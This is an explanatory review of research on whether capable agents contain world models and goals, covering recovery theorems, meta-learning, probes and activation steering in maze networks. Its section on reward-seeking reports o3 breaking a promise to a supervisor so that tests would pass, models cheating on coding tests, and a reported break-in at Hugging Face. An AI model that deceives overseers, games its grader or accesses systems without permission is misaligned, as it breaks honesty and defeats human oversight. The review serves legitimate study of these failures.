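The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the ring's floor is slippery, so that a clockwise step from room 0 leads to room 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent in room 0. A researcher who doesn't know this probability gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can first stop for one turn, then attempt the clockwise step from room 0 five times and reach room 1 at most k times. Or it can first step anticlockwise, then make the same five attempts and reach room 1 more than k times.

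The agent has to return to room 0 between attempts, but it has no deadline, so a sensible agent always gets back eventually. Its chance of achieving the goal therefore depends only on its first move and how slippery the floor is.

| k | Chance if it stops first (at most k successes) | Chance if it goes anticlockwise first (more than k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 16.3% | 83.7% |
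| 3 | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 83.2% | 16.8% |

An optimal agent goes anticlockwise for every k up to 3 and switches to stopping at k = 4. The switch happens at the median number of successes, so the estimate is (4 − 0.5)/5 = 0.7. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, because a true probability of 0.75 would produce the same switch. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 could also switch at k = 3, where the two chances are close, and the estimate would then be 0.5.

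Each attempt counts as two subgoals (making the attempt and getting the required result), and the opening move adds one. Five attempts therefore make a goal of depth 11, and fifty make a goal of depth 101. The researcher needs to see only the agent's opening moves, and can recover the whole map by repeating the procedure for every transition. Although the theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, the proof requires competence only at a small family of goals for each transition.

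### Agents that look only one step ahead

At depth 1 the bound becomes infinite. This could mean that short-sighted agents can do without a model, or only that the proof doesn't cover them. To find out, Richens and colleagues studied *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals about the very next state. By Theorem 2, even a perfect myopic agent's policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability.

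Suppose we list the agent's preferred action for every room and every set of target rooms. The list shows which action is at least as likely as the others to reach a target, but not how likely. The same list would be optimal in a world where all actions have identical effects, because no choice is wrong there, and the chance of moving from room 0 to room 1 in such a world could be anything from 0 to 1.

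### Agents that fail some goals completely

Theorem 1 makes the strong assumption that the failure rate holds for every goal. One of the Craftax agents described earlier never made an iron pickaxe, although a perfect agent could. Its failure rate on that goal is 1, so the bound places no limit on the error.

Richens and colleagues tested recovery on agents with this problem. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. At every depth tested, all the agents failed some goals completely. The researchers then applied a simplified version of the recovery procedure, which used only the agents' choices. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

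| Maximum goal depth | After 500 steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

So recovery can work even when an agent fails completely at some goals, as long as it does well on average. Beyond a depth of about 100, longer goals barely improved recovery, probably because the remaining errors came from the agents themselves. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model designers put there and doesn't test whether an agent built without one would develop one.

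*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines an agent's *regret* on a goal as the share of the best possible success rate that it misses. The paper proves that if the average regret over the either-or goals is low and the goals are deep, the average error in the recovered probabilities is also low. The result holds even if the agent fails completely on some goals, and it also covers agents that randomize their choices.

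Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that uneven competence is unavoidable. They consider agents with no memory, whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is optimal, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Testing an imperfect agent of this kind on ever longer goals therefore can't keep tightening the bound.

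Their solution is to work one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its choices give a good estimate of that transition's probability, however badly it does elsewhere. In a maze with 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed this check, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door along nearly optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops. (These agents, too, planned on an explicit learned map.)

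The check requires the true probability, or a good independent estimate, for comparison. Lu and colleagues prove that a wrong model of the world can fit the behaviour of an agent that is not competent. An observer then can't tell whether the agent has false beliefs or plans badly.

Similarly, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents that follow language instructions must have partial world models, which cover the actions relevant to what users want. In tabletop robot tasks, agents searching with partial models considered fewer options and earned higher rewards than those searching with full ones.

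### Random choices and hidden states

An agent that tosses a coin on every either-or goal achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices give no information about the dynamics. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) therefore extends the theorem to random policies only for δ below 1/2. The guarantee is also weaker for these policies. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for deterministic policies.

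Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Each goal lets the agent choose between aiming for r successes in a row and aiming for q failures in a row. If p is the probability of success, an optimal agent aims for the successes when pʳ is greater than (1 − p)^q, so its choices across different values of r and q reveal p.

More surprisingly, the theorem still holds when the agent can't see which state it is in. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all fifty attempts. Only its first action requires knowing the odds, and it could achieve the goal without ever finding out. The theorem holds here because the goals refer to true states. If they referred to what the agent observes, and every room looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities and nobody could recover them from it. Cifuentes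 adds that rewarding speed might also make the result false.

Nayebi instead asks what an agent with a limited view has to remember. Suppose two histories both end in a view of the same corridor. A clockwise step reveals a lamp with probability 0.75 after the first history and 0.25 after the second, and the agent has to bet on whether the lamp will appear. If its memory is identical after both histories, it bets the same way in both cases. Betting on the lamp is the best choice after the first history, but after the second it wins 25% of the time instead of a possible 75%, a regret of two thirds. The average regret over the two histories is one third, and no other way of betting with the same memory lowers it. Any agent that does better must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

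These bets show only which outcome is more likely. An agent should bet on the lamp whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9, and Nayebi proves that in general no collection of such bets determines the probabilities. An experimenter can find the probability an agent assigns by offering it a choice between betting on the lamp and entering a lottery with known odds, then varying those odds until the agent switches. Even knowing the likely results of every action, though, still doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

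Nayebi also derives a form of modularity. If an agent's tasks fall into separate groups, low average regret requires its memory to keep the distinctions that matter for each group. But the result only concerns which information the memory keeps, so a single memory could satisfy it without storing each group's information separately.

### One goal leaves most of the world open

All these recovery procedures require an agent that accepts many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much a policy for a single reward function reveals. They start from an observer who knows the reward but considers all possible transition probabilities equally likely. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal then gives the observer exactly

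number of states × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment. This holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. For a world the size of the ring, with six states and three actions, it comes to 6 × log₂ 3, or about 9.5 bits. In almost every environment exactly one action is best in each state, so each entry in the policy rules out some environments. But transition probabilities are real numbers, and specifying them completely would take infinitely many bits.

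In the original ring, a policy for a single goal can leave out part of the dynamics. Suppose an agent always heads for room 2 and goes clockwise if both ways are equally long. From room 5 it goes through rooms 0 and 1, and from room 4 it goes through room 3, so it never uses the passage between rooms 4 and 5. Its policy would be just as good if that passage were closed, so nobody could tell from the policy whether it was. If the agent also accepted room 5 as a goal, its move from room 4 would show whether the passage was open.

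An agent can therefore perform its only task perfectly without encoding most of the dynamics. If researchers find a fuller model inside such an agent, something other than the need to act optimally must explain it.

### Encoded information and separate parts

*How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an informal account of Harwood and colleagues' result, warns that finding information in an agent's actions is far from showing that the agent contains anything structured like a world model. The same caution applies to agents with many goals.

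Theorem 1 treats an agent as a mapping from histories and goals to actions, so a big enough lookup table counts as an agent. If the table lists a good action for every history and goal, it satisfies the theorem as well as a planner does, even though no two of its entries share anything. Similarly, someone could draw a railway map from a complete list of directions between every pair of stations, even though the list itself contains no map.

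On the slippery floor, the number 0.7 would not appear in the table, but the point where the entries switch from "anticlockwise" to "stop" implies it. If the floor dries and the step starts to succeed 90% of the time, the planner can correct its single estimate for that step. In the table, the switch for goals with fifty attempts moves from k = 35 to k = 45, so ten entries need changing for those goals alone. If somebody corrected these entries but not the ones for Cifuentes's simpler goals, the two families of goals would imply different probabilities for the same step.

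When Richens and colleagues write that general agents "contain" world models, they mean that the policy encodes the information. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model, for instance to plan. An agent could meet all the theorem's conditions and still fail the sharing test.

The theorem provides no evidence that the goal is separate either, because it assumes a goal input. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their procedure derives a model from a policy and a goal, so whoever runs it must be able to set the goal and know what each setting means. It can't be run on an agent trained for one fixed reward, because that agent has no goal input.

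One variant of the theorem may help to distinguish false beliefs from unwanted goals. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, the same procedure recovers that model, including any mistakes. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, and the lookup table is a reason to doubt that assumption.

### Does limited capacity force sharing?

The usual reply is that no real network could hold such a table. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* makes this argument: one can imagine an infinite lookup table that perfectly impersonates an agent, but real machine learning models have limited memory. A network that can't store every answer would have to store something it can use to work them out.

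The full set of goals is too large to memorise. Cifuentes notes that it grows doubly exponentially with depth. In the six-room ring, the number of goals with a depth of 2 has about 186 billion digits.

But the proof needs only a tiny fraction of these goals. Covering every transition in the ring takes roughly 5,000 either-or goals with fifty attempts each. Each goal requires an opening move and a rule for getting back to the room being tested, so a table with fewer than 40,000 entries could handle all of them from a fixed starting room. The smaller version of Meta Motivo has 25 million parameters, so limited capacity does little to rule out memorisation of the goals used in the proof. The argument against memorisation is much stronger for an agent that also succeeds at a huge variety of others, especially ones it never trained on.

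Even then, saving space doesn't have to produce a single body of knowledge separate from the goal. A network could share knowledge within groups of similar goals and duplicate it between groups, as TD-MPC2 could by learning slightly different physics for walking and running. It could also share a lot of knowledge across goals and still mix the goal into it, as Hong and colleagues' robot arm seemed to.

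To support the reply, researchers would need to show that tighter capacity leads to more sharing. They could train networks of several sizes on the same goals, change one fact about the world, and let each network practise only some of its goals. They could then measure the result with the recovery procedure. For example, the procedure might estimate the slipperiness of the floor separately from two families of goals. If the agent retrains on only one family after the floor dries, both estimates should change in a network with a shared model, but only the retrained family's estimate would change in a network that had memorised its answers.

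Evidence from inside the network would be more direct. If editing the representation of one passage changed the agent's routes to every goal that depends on that passage, the agent would be using the same knowledge of it for all those goals. A later section describes signs of planning that researchers have found inside some agents built without a model.

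## Agents that must infer the goal

The theorem's recovery procedure requires an agent whose goal someone can set. An agent whose reward moves around the ring unannounced has no goal input, so it must infer the reward's location from experience. Learning to do this is a form of *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which training on many tasks teaches an agent to adapt quickly to a new one.

### A belief in place of a goal input

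Suppose an agent plays a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.2. The better arm changes at random from game to game, and nobody tells the agent which it is. Before the first pull, each arm has a probability of 0.5 of being the better one. If the agent pulls the left arm and it pays, Bayes' rule gives

P(left is better | payment) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

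A second payment from the left arm would raise this belief to 16/17, or about 0.94, while a blank would return it to 0.5. Every result multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so the agent only has to remember one whole number, the count of results that favour the left arm minus the count of those that favour the right. The best policy is to pull whichever arm is more likely to be the better one. (In this game both arms are equally informative, so the agent never has to try the worse-looking arm just to learn about it.)

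The agent uses its belief the way a goal-conditioned agent uses a goal input. The policy π(a | h) splits into a step that turns the history h into a belief and a step that turns the belief into an action, and the second step is the same in every game. If somebody changed the belief from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent would pull the right arm instead. But the change would probably not last, because if the left arm really is better, the right arm will come up blank 80% of the time, and each blank will move the belief back towards the left.

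Whether the belief is about a goal is also debatable. Under the definitions in the first section, moving the reward changes the objective but not the transitions. For the agent, though, which arm is better is one more fact to discover. Its underlying aim of collecting reward is in the weights rather than the belief, and never changes.

RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, lets a recurrent network learn such a procedure by itself. At each step, the network receives its last action and reward along with the new observation. As with AdA, the memory carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes, so the agent can adapt without changing its weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains those weights to increase the total reward over the series of episodes. The memory doesn't have to hold a belief, as long as what it holds helps to earn reward.

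In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik and colleagues (2020) tested whether such memories match the Bayesian calculation. They used prediction and bandit problems simple enough that they could work out the ideal behaviour, and the trained networks behaved much like the ideal agent. They then learned a mapping from the memory states of one agent to those of the other, and found that one could approximately simulate the other. For small problems like the slot machine, this is good evidence that the memory contains something equivalent to the belief, although it could be spread across the whole memory.

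### Giving the inferred task its own variable

Other designs represent the inferred task in a separate variable. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) contrasts recurrent agents like RL², which carry the context implicitly in memory, with agents like PEARL (2019) and VariBAD (2021), which learn an explicit task variable and have a separate training objective for inferring it.

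PEARL's encoder turns a set of recorded transitions into a probability distribution over a short vector z. The agent draws one z from this distribution and gives it to the policy as if it were a goal. If the agent assigned a probability of 0.8 to the left arm being better in the slot machine game, it would act as if that were true on about 80% of draws. VariBAD instead gives its policy a description of the whole distribution, including its uncertainty, so the policy can learn when to gather more information.

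Both variables can contain more than a goal, even though they look like goal inputs. PEARL's encoder learns largely from errors in the agent's value estimates, and values depend on both the reward and the layout of the world. VariBAD's encoder learns to produce a variable that helps a second network predict rewards and next states. If the reward in the ring is in room 4 and one passage is closed, z may have to describe both facts, and neither method's training ensures that z uses separate numbers for them.

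### What the memory has to keep

Yamin and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the agent is given its goal but has to infer how the world works. In their ForkWorld, a corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower branch. The "up" and "down" actions work normally in one version and are swapped in the other, so reaching the same goal requires opposite actions at the fork in the two versions.

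Their first theorem states how different the agent's memory must be in the two versions. Suppose that in both versions, the agent's return is within ε of the return of an agent that already knows which version it is in. Suppose also that it reaches the fork at step t with probability at least ρ, and that a wrong action there costs at least Δ. Then the difference between the two distributions of memory states at the fork is at least

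1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ρ γᵗ Δ) for each version

on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the agent always reaches the fork, discounting is negligible, ε is 0.05 and Δ is 0.5, then each η is 0.1 and the difference is at least 0.8.

The proof uses only the fact that the best actions differ, so the same argument would work for a hidden goal. It also shows that if the same actions are best in two versions of the world, the agent can do equally well without remembering which one it is in.

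Yamin and colleagues trained several agents on ForkWorld, with eight runs each. They then trained linear probes to identify the version from an agent's activations when the agent returned to the fork after trying a branch.

| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of the probe on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Receives the last few states and actions | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent, receives states | 75% | 97% |
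| Recurrent, receives states and actions | 78% | 100% |

The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it could have got by guessing. Training pushed it toward opposite choices at the fork, and it often failed to pick one before time ran out. Inability to infer the version doesn't seem to be why the recurrent agents failed, because one that was told the version also succeeded only 78% of the time.

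When the agents first arrived at the fork, the probes were no more accurate than chance. An agent can't tell from the corridor which way the actions work, so it has to try one and observe the result. No agent can satisfy the theorem's condition on that first visit, so the theorem applies only once the agent has had an opportunity to learn how the actions work.

The researchers also trained a small network to predict the agent's next position from its memory and action. At the fork, the network's error was 17% for the recurrent agent that received only states, compared with 46% for always predicting the most common result. For the agent without memory, the network did no better than that baseline. A second theorem shows that such predictions are possible whenever the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for a rich set of goals about the next state. This condition is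 demanding, and doing well at the original goals doesn't guarantee it.

If ForkWorld hid the goal as well as how the controls work, the agent's memory could mix the two. "Up" is the right action for the upper branch with normal controls and for the lower branch with swapped controls. An agent could succeed every time by remembering only "press up", and nobody could tell from that memory which branch was its goal or how it thought the controls worked.

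### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reinforcement learning can give language models a similar problem. The user states the task, but the reward comes from a *grader*, an automated process that scores the model's output, for example by running tests on its code. The model may have to guess what the grader checks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that pursues the developers' intentions.

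To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs. They generated thousands of articles, memos and transcripts set in a world where, for instance, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model complying, because the model might simply imitate that. The measure of reward-seeking is

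grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

If the first copy wrote comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of 0, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

The measure gives two parties conflicting preferences because models tend to assume that different parties want the same thing. In an early trial, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

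Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, and it sometimes exposes reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even outputs, and the model answered 4. But models can recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they think the evaluator wants to see.

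### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run aimed at improving capabilities, with no safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional European law that served as a control. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features of coding style and two directions of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

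On average, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the models were not just becoming more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences. The increase was clear on short Python problems but mixed on two of the other three main sets of tasks.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can finish its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

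| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late version broke its promise at a rate close to that 87% before it received any documents, which suggests it may already have expected its grader to reward finished tasks.

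In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the tests would fail unless it edited the file. It made the promise anyway and broke it. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but it clearly shows an AI understanding what people want and still not acting on it, a possibility raised in the first section.

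The team checked the method on versions of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to please a particular party. The method mostly identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average grader gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 points in GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

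The evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, since the researchers didn't compare the copies with the original models on a wide range of unrelated tasks. Højmark and colleagues add that they had to refine their documents and training method extensively, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could just mean that the method wasn't working properly. This makes it hard to interpret vigji's replication attempt, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), which tested the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect.

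### A fixed aim with a changeable target

We can write a reward-seeking policy as π(a | s, ĝ), where ĝ is the model's estimate of what its grader rewards. This estimate replaces the goal input g, and the model infers it from what it has read and observed. When new documents changed ĝ, the model's behaviour changed too, but its underlying aim of satisfying the grader stayed the same, like the slot machine player's aim of collecting payments.

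In such a model, the immediate goal is itself a piece of knowledge, so a new fact about the grader can change what the model pursues without anyone rewriting a goal slot. The late version of o3 broke few promises when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. But this good behaviour depends on a belief that later evidence could overturn, so the model may be harder to correct than it looks. Højmark and colleagues also point out that the target is undefined when no grader is present.

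Their definition also covers models that please the grader only to protect another objective, for example by avoiding changes to their weights. In that case, ĝ would be more like a subgoal that a manager gives to a worker, and measuring the grader gap would not reveal the final goal.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

If the reward in the ring is always in room 2, an agent can learn to always walk there. Moving the reward makes that habit fail, but finding out where the reward is still works. Varied training often removes unwanted habits this way, but Højmark and colleagues argue that it may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates each grader earns high reward in every environment.

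Varied training might even encourage it, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* explores with a mathematical toy model.

This might happen because, as the number of environments grows, a strategy that works everywhere gains a larger advantage over habits that are useful in only one. Suppose a training run spreads 10,000 episodes evenly over ten environments. A habit that is useful in only one of them gets 1,000 episodes of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets ten. The general strategy can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes in both cases.

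In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. On a log-log plot of variety against initial probability, the boundary between where it becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so every tenfold drop in initial probability requires about the same multiplicative increase in variety.

But variety in training environments also favours general strategies other than reward-seeking. A model that works out what its user wants can do well in many environments if the graders reward that. Variety could therefore favour reward-seeking most strongly where graders reward something other than what users want.

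Arguments about which traits spread during training have so far been mostly qualitative. To help test them, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that cause misaligned traits.

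### A general strategy or a set of habits

The rival explanation is that the model has a large set of learned habits that different contexts trigger, rather than a general aim of satisfying graders. It might have learned to skip difficult tests in one kind of coding environment and to admit failure in another, without representing a grader in either. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) therefore separates reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Its example of hacking without seeking is a well-known game-playing agent that earned a high reward by spinning its boat in circles but had no concept of a reward process. Conversely, a model that decides not to cheat on a test only because it expects the grader to notice is seeking reward without hacking.

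The coding-style results are hard to explain with habits alone. The researchers invented the grader's preference for single quotes after reinforcement learning had ended, so reinforcement learning could not have taught o3 the habit of using single quotes whenever a grader preferred them. A copy of the model trained on the reverse preference also tended to change in the opposite direction. A general habit of following any preference it had read about would have applied to the preferences of users and the leadership as well.

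Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, gives a less controlled example, an incident in which models hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. He argues that their training had surely never rewarded this, so they must have derived it from the pursuit of high reward. This is plausible, but a general habit of getting around obstacles could also have led to the break-in.

Højmark and colleagues, however, treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model might reason about graders when it writes code but rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary conversation. The two explanations can therefore both be partly right. A model could have a general strategy of following its beliefs about the grader, and learned habits could determine when it uses that strategy.

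### Testing an inferred goal

An agent with no goal input can take the swap test only indirectly, through a change in its beliefs. The slot machine player passes easily, because new evidence makes it switch arms without any change to its weights. The o3 experiment is a less clean test, because it changed the weights to change the beliefs.

An inferred goal can be very limited on the novelty test. The slot machine player's single number can represent only two possibilities. If both arms started paying with probability 0.5, the number would drift at random, and no value would be correct. o3 did better because it followed invented preferences, although the coding styles themselves were familiar.

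Whether these agents share facts between goals depends on when their memory resets. Training rewards an RL² agent for remembering a closed passage only if the passage matters for its current goal, because its memory is erased before the next task begins. AdA's training has the same limitation. Yamin and colleagues' argument suggests that if the goal changed while the memory carried over, a near-optimal agent would have to remember any fact that affected which actions were best under the later goals.

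For the location test, the ForkWorld probes decoded the inferred version of the world almost perfectly, but the researchers didn't edit that representation. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from editing in a much larger model, Claude Fable 5. In a 2026 Anthropic report, probes on that model could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit for reward from harder ones. Steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model was evidently using that representation, but the fall in reward does not show that it had begun to pursue a different goal competently.

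## Maze networks trained on one fixed reward

Unlike an agent that has to infer its goal, an agent rewarded for the same thing in every episode doesn't need to keep track of a goal that changes from task to task. Researchers have nevertheless searched for a goal inside one such agent, a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese. The network has no goal input to swap and no memory to carry a new fact from one step to the next, so most of the evidence about it comes from the location test.

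### The right skills and the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mouse on randomly generated mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it went to the corner instead of to the cheese. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent outside its training conditions keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. If the mouse had kept walking into walls, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

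The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only cheese. But going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward in every training maze, so the outcome depended on which of the two was easier for the network to learn. (Evan Hubinger came up with the idea for such an experiment in 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025).)

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from confusion by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward, and the path's probability is averaged over many possible rewards. In the second, the agent follows an arbitrary rule that assigns an action to each situation. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first explanation, they count the failure as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, a policy that headed for the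 goal's old location was goal-directed with a probability above 99.9%. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Agents rely less on the reward's location when it varies during training. In the platform game CoinRun, agents trained with a coin at the right-hand end of every level ran to the end and mostly ignored coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this behavior. The maze agent needed more variation, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large area around the corner.

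Different parts of an agent can also learn different wrong goals. The CoinRun agent's critic gave the highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. So the critic valued reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

### Choosing between the cheese and the corner

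Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied another of these maze networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. It has 3.5 million parameters and receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. They tested it on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that area and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting that it would do so would be right equally often.

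Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It was less likely to succeed if the cheese was far from the top-right corner, many steps from the fork, or far from the fork in a straight line. The distance to the corner was the most informative. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point.

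The influence of straight-line distance is odd, because discounted reward depends only on the number of steps the mouse takes. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby triggers the mouse to pursue it, and that the network has several context-dependent goals. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), reports that the mouse sometimes goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In the comments, the team points out that going to the corner would not have maximised reward in training, since the cheese could be anywhere in the 5-by-5 area. The network therefore didn't simply learn one of the goals that earned full reward.

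Goals that training never specified can still be orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers put every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. They gave each object a score so that

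P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. These agents had never encountered two objects at once in training, so training had not required their preferences to be consistent.

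Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, even when the second lacked them. Shape generally mattered more to them than colour, but colour mattered more in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where a mouse trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which features an agent comes to value seems to depend on details of the network and the objects.

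The scores resemble the weights in successor features, since both summarise what the agent prefers in a short list of numbers. But Brown and Young calculated the scores from behaviour, and the network may not store anything like them.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Halfway through Mini and colleagues' network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*, each laid out roughly like the picture of the maze. The researchers looked through the channels and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese.

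The researchers tested these channels by running the network on one maze while copying in the 11 channels from another. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Over 200 mazes, such copying changed the most likely action at the fork in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the second maze had its cheese somewhere else. So the channels mostly affect behaviour through the cheese's location, but they also carry a little other information.

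A control experiment measured the average change in action probabilities across every square of 30 mazes. With the 11 cheese channels, the change was 1.26% when the cheese was at a random location in the second maze and 0.88% when it was at the same location. With 11 other randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese channels had more effect when the cheese's location differed, though the gap is modest. The effect may be larger than average at a few important squares.

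The researchers then manually set a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but it still found its way around the walls.

To measure how well this works for any square, they took the shortest route to it and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities p of each correct step:

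score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

For example, a route of two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36 = 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. Placing real cheese on the target square scored even higher, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

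These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates. A mouse that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. In a comment on the blog post, a team member guessed that the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left of the largest mazes and 14% for the bottom right. These results are a partial pass on the location test.

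### Adding and subtracting activations

The team also steered the mouse without choosing a target square. They put the mouse at its starting position and ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese. The *cheese vector* is the activations with the cheese minus the activations without it. For example, if two activations were (4, 1) with the cheese and (1, 1) without it, the vector would be (3, 0). Subtracting this vector from later activations of (5, 2) would leave (2, 2).

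At the starting position, subtracting the vector gives the activations for a maze without cheese. The researchers subtracted the same vector wherever the mouse was, although this might not have worked at other positions. Over 100 mazes, the subtraction made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made its movements somewhat incoherent, so general disruption did not cause the effect.

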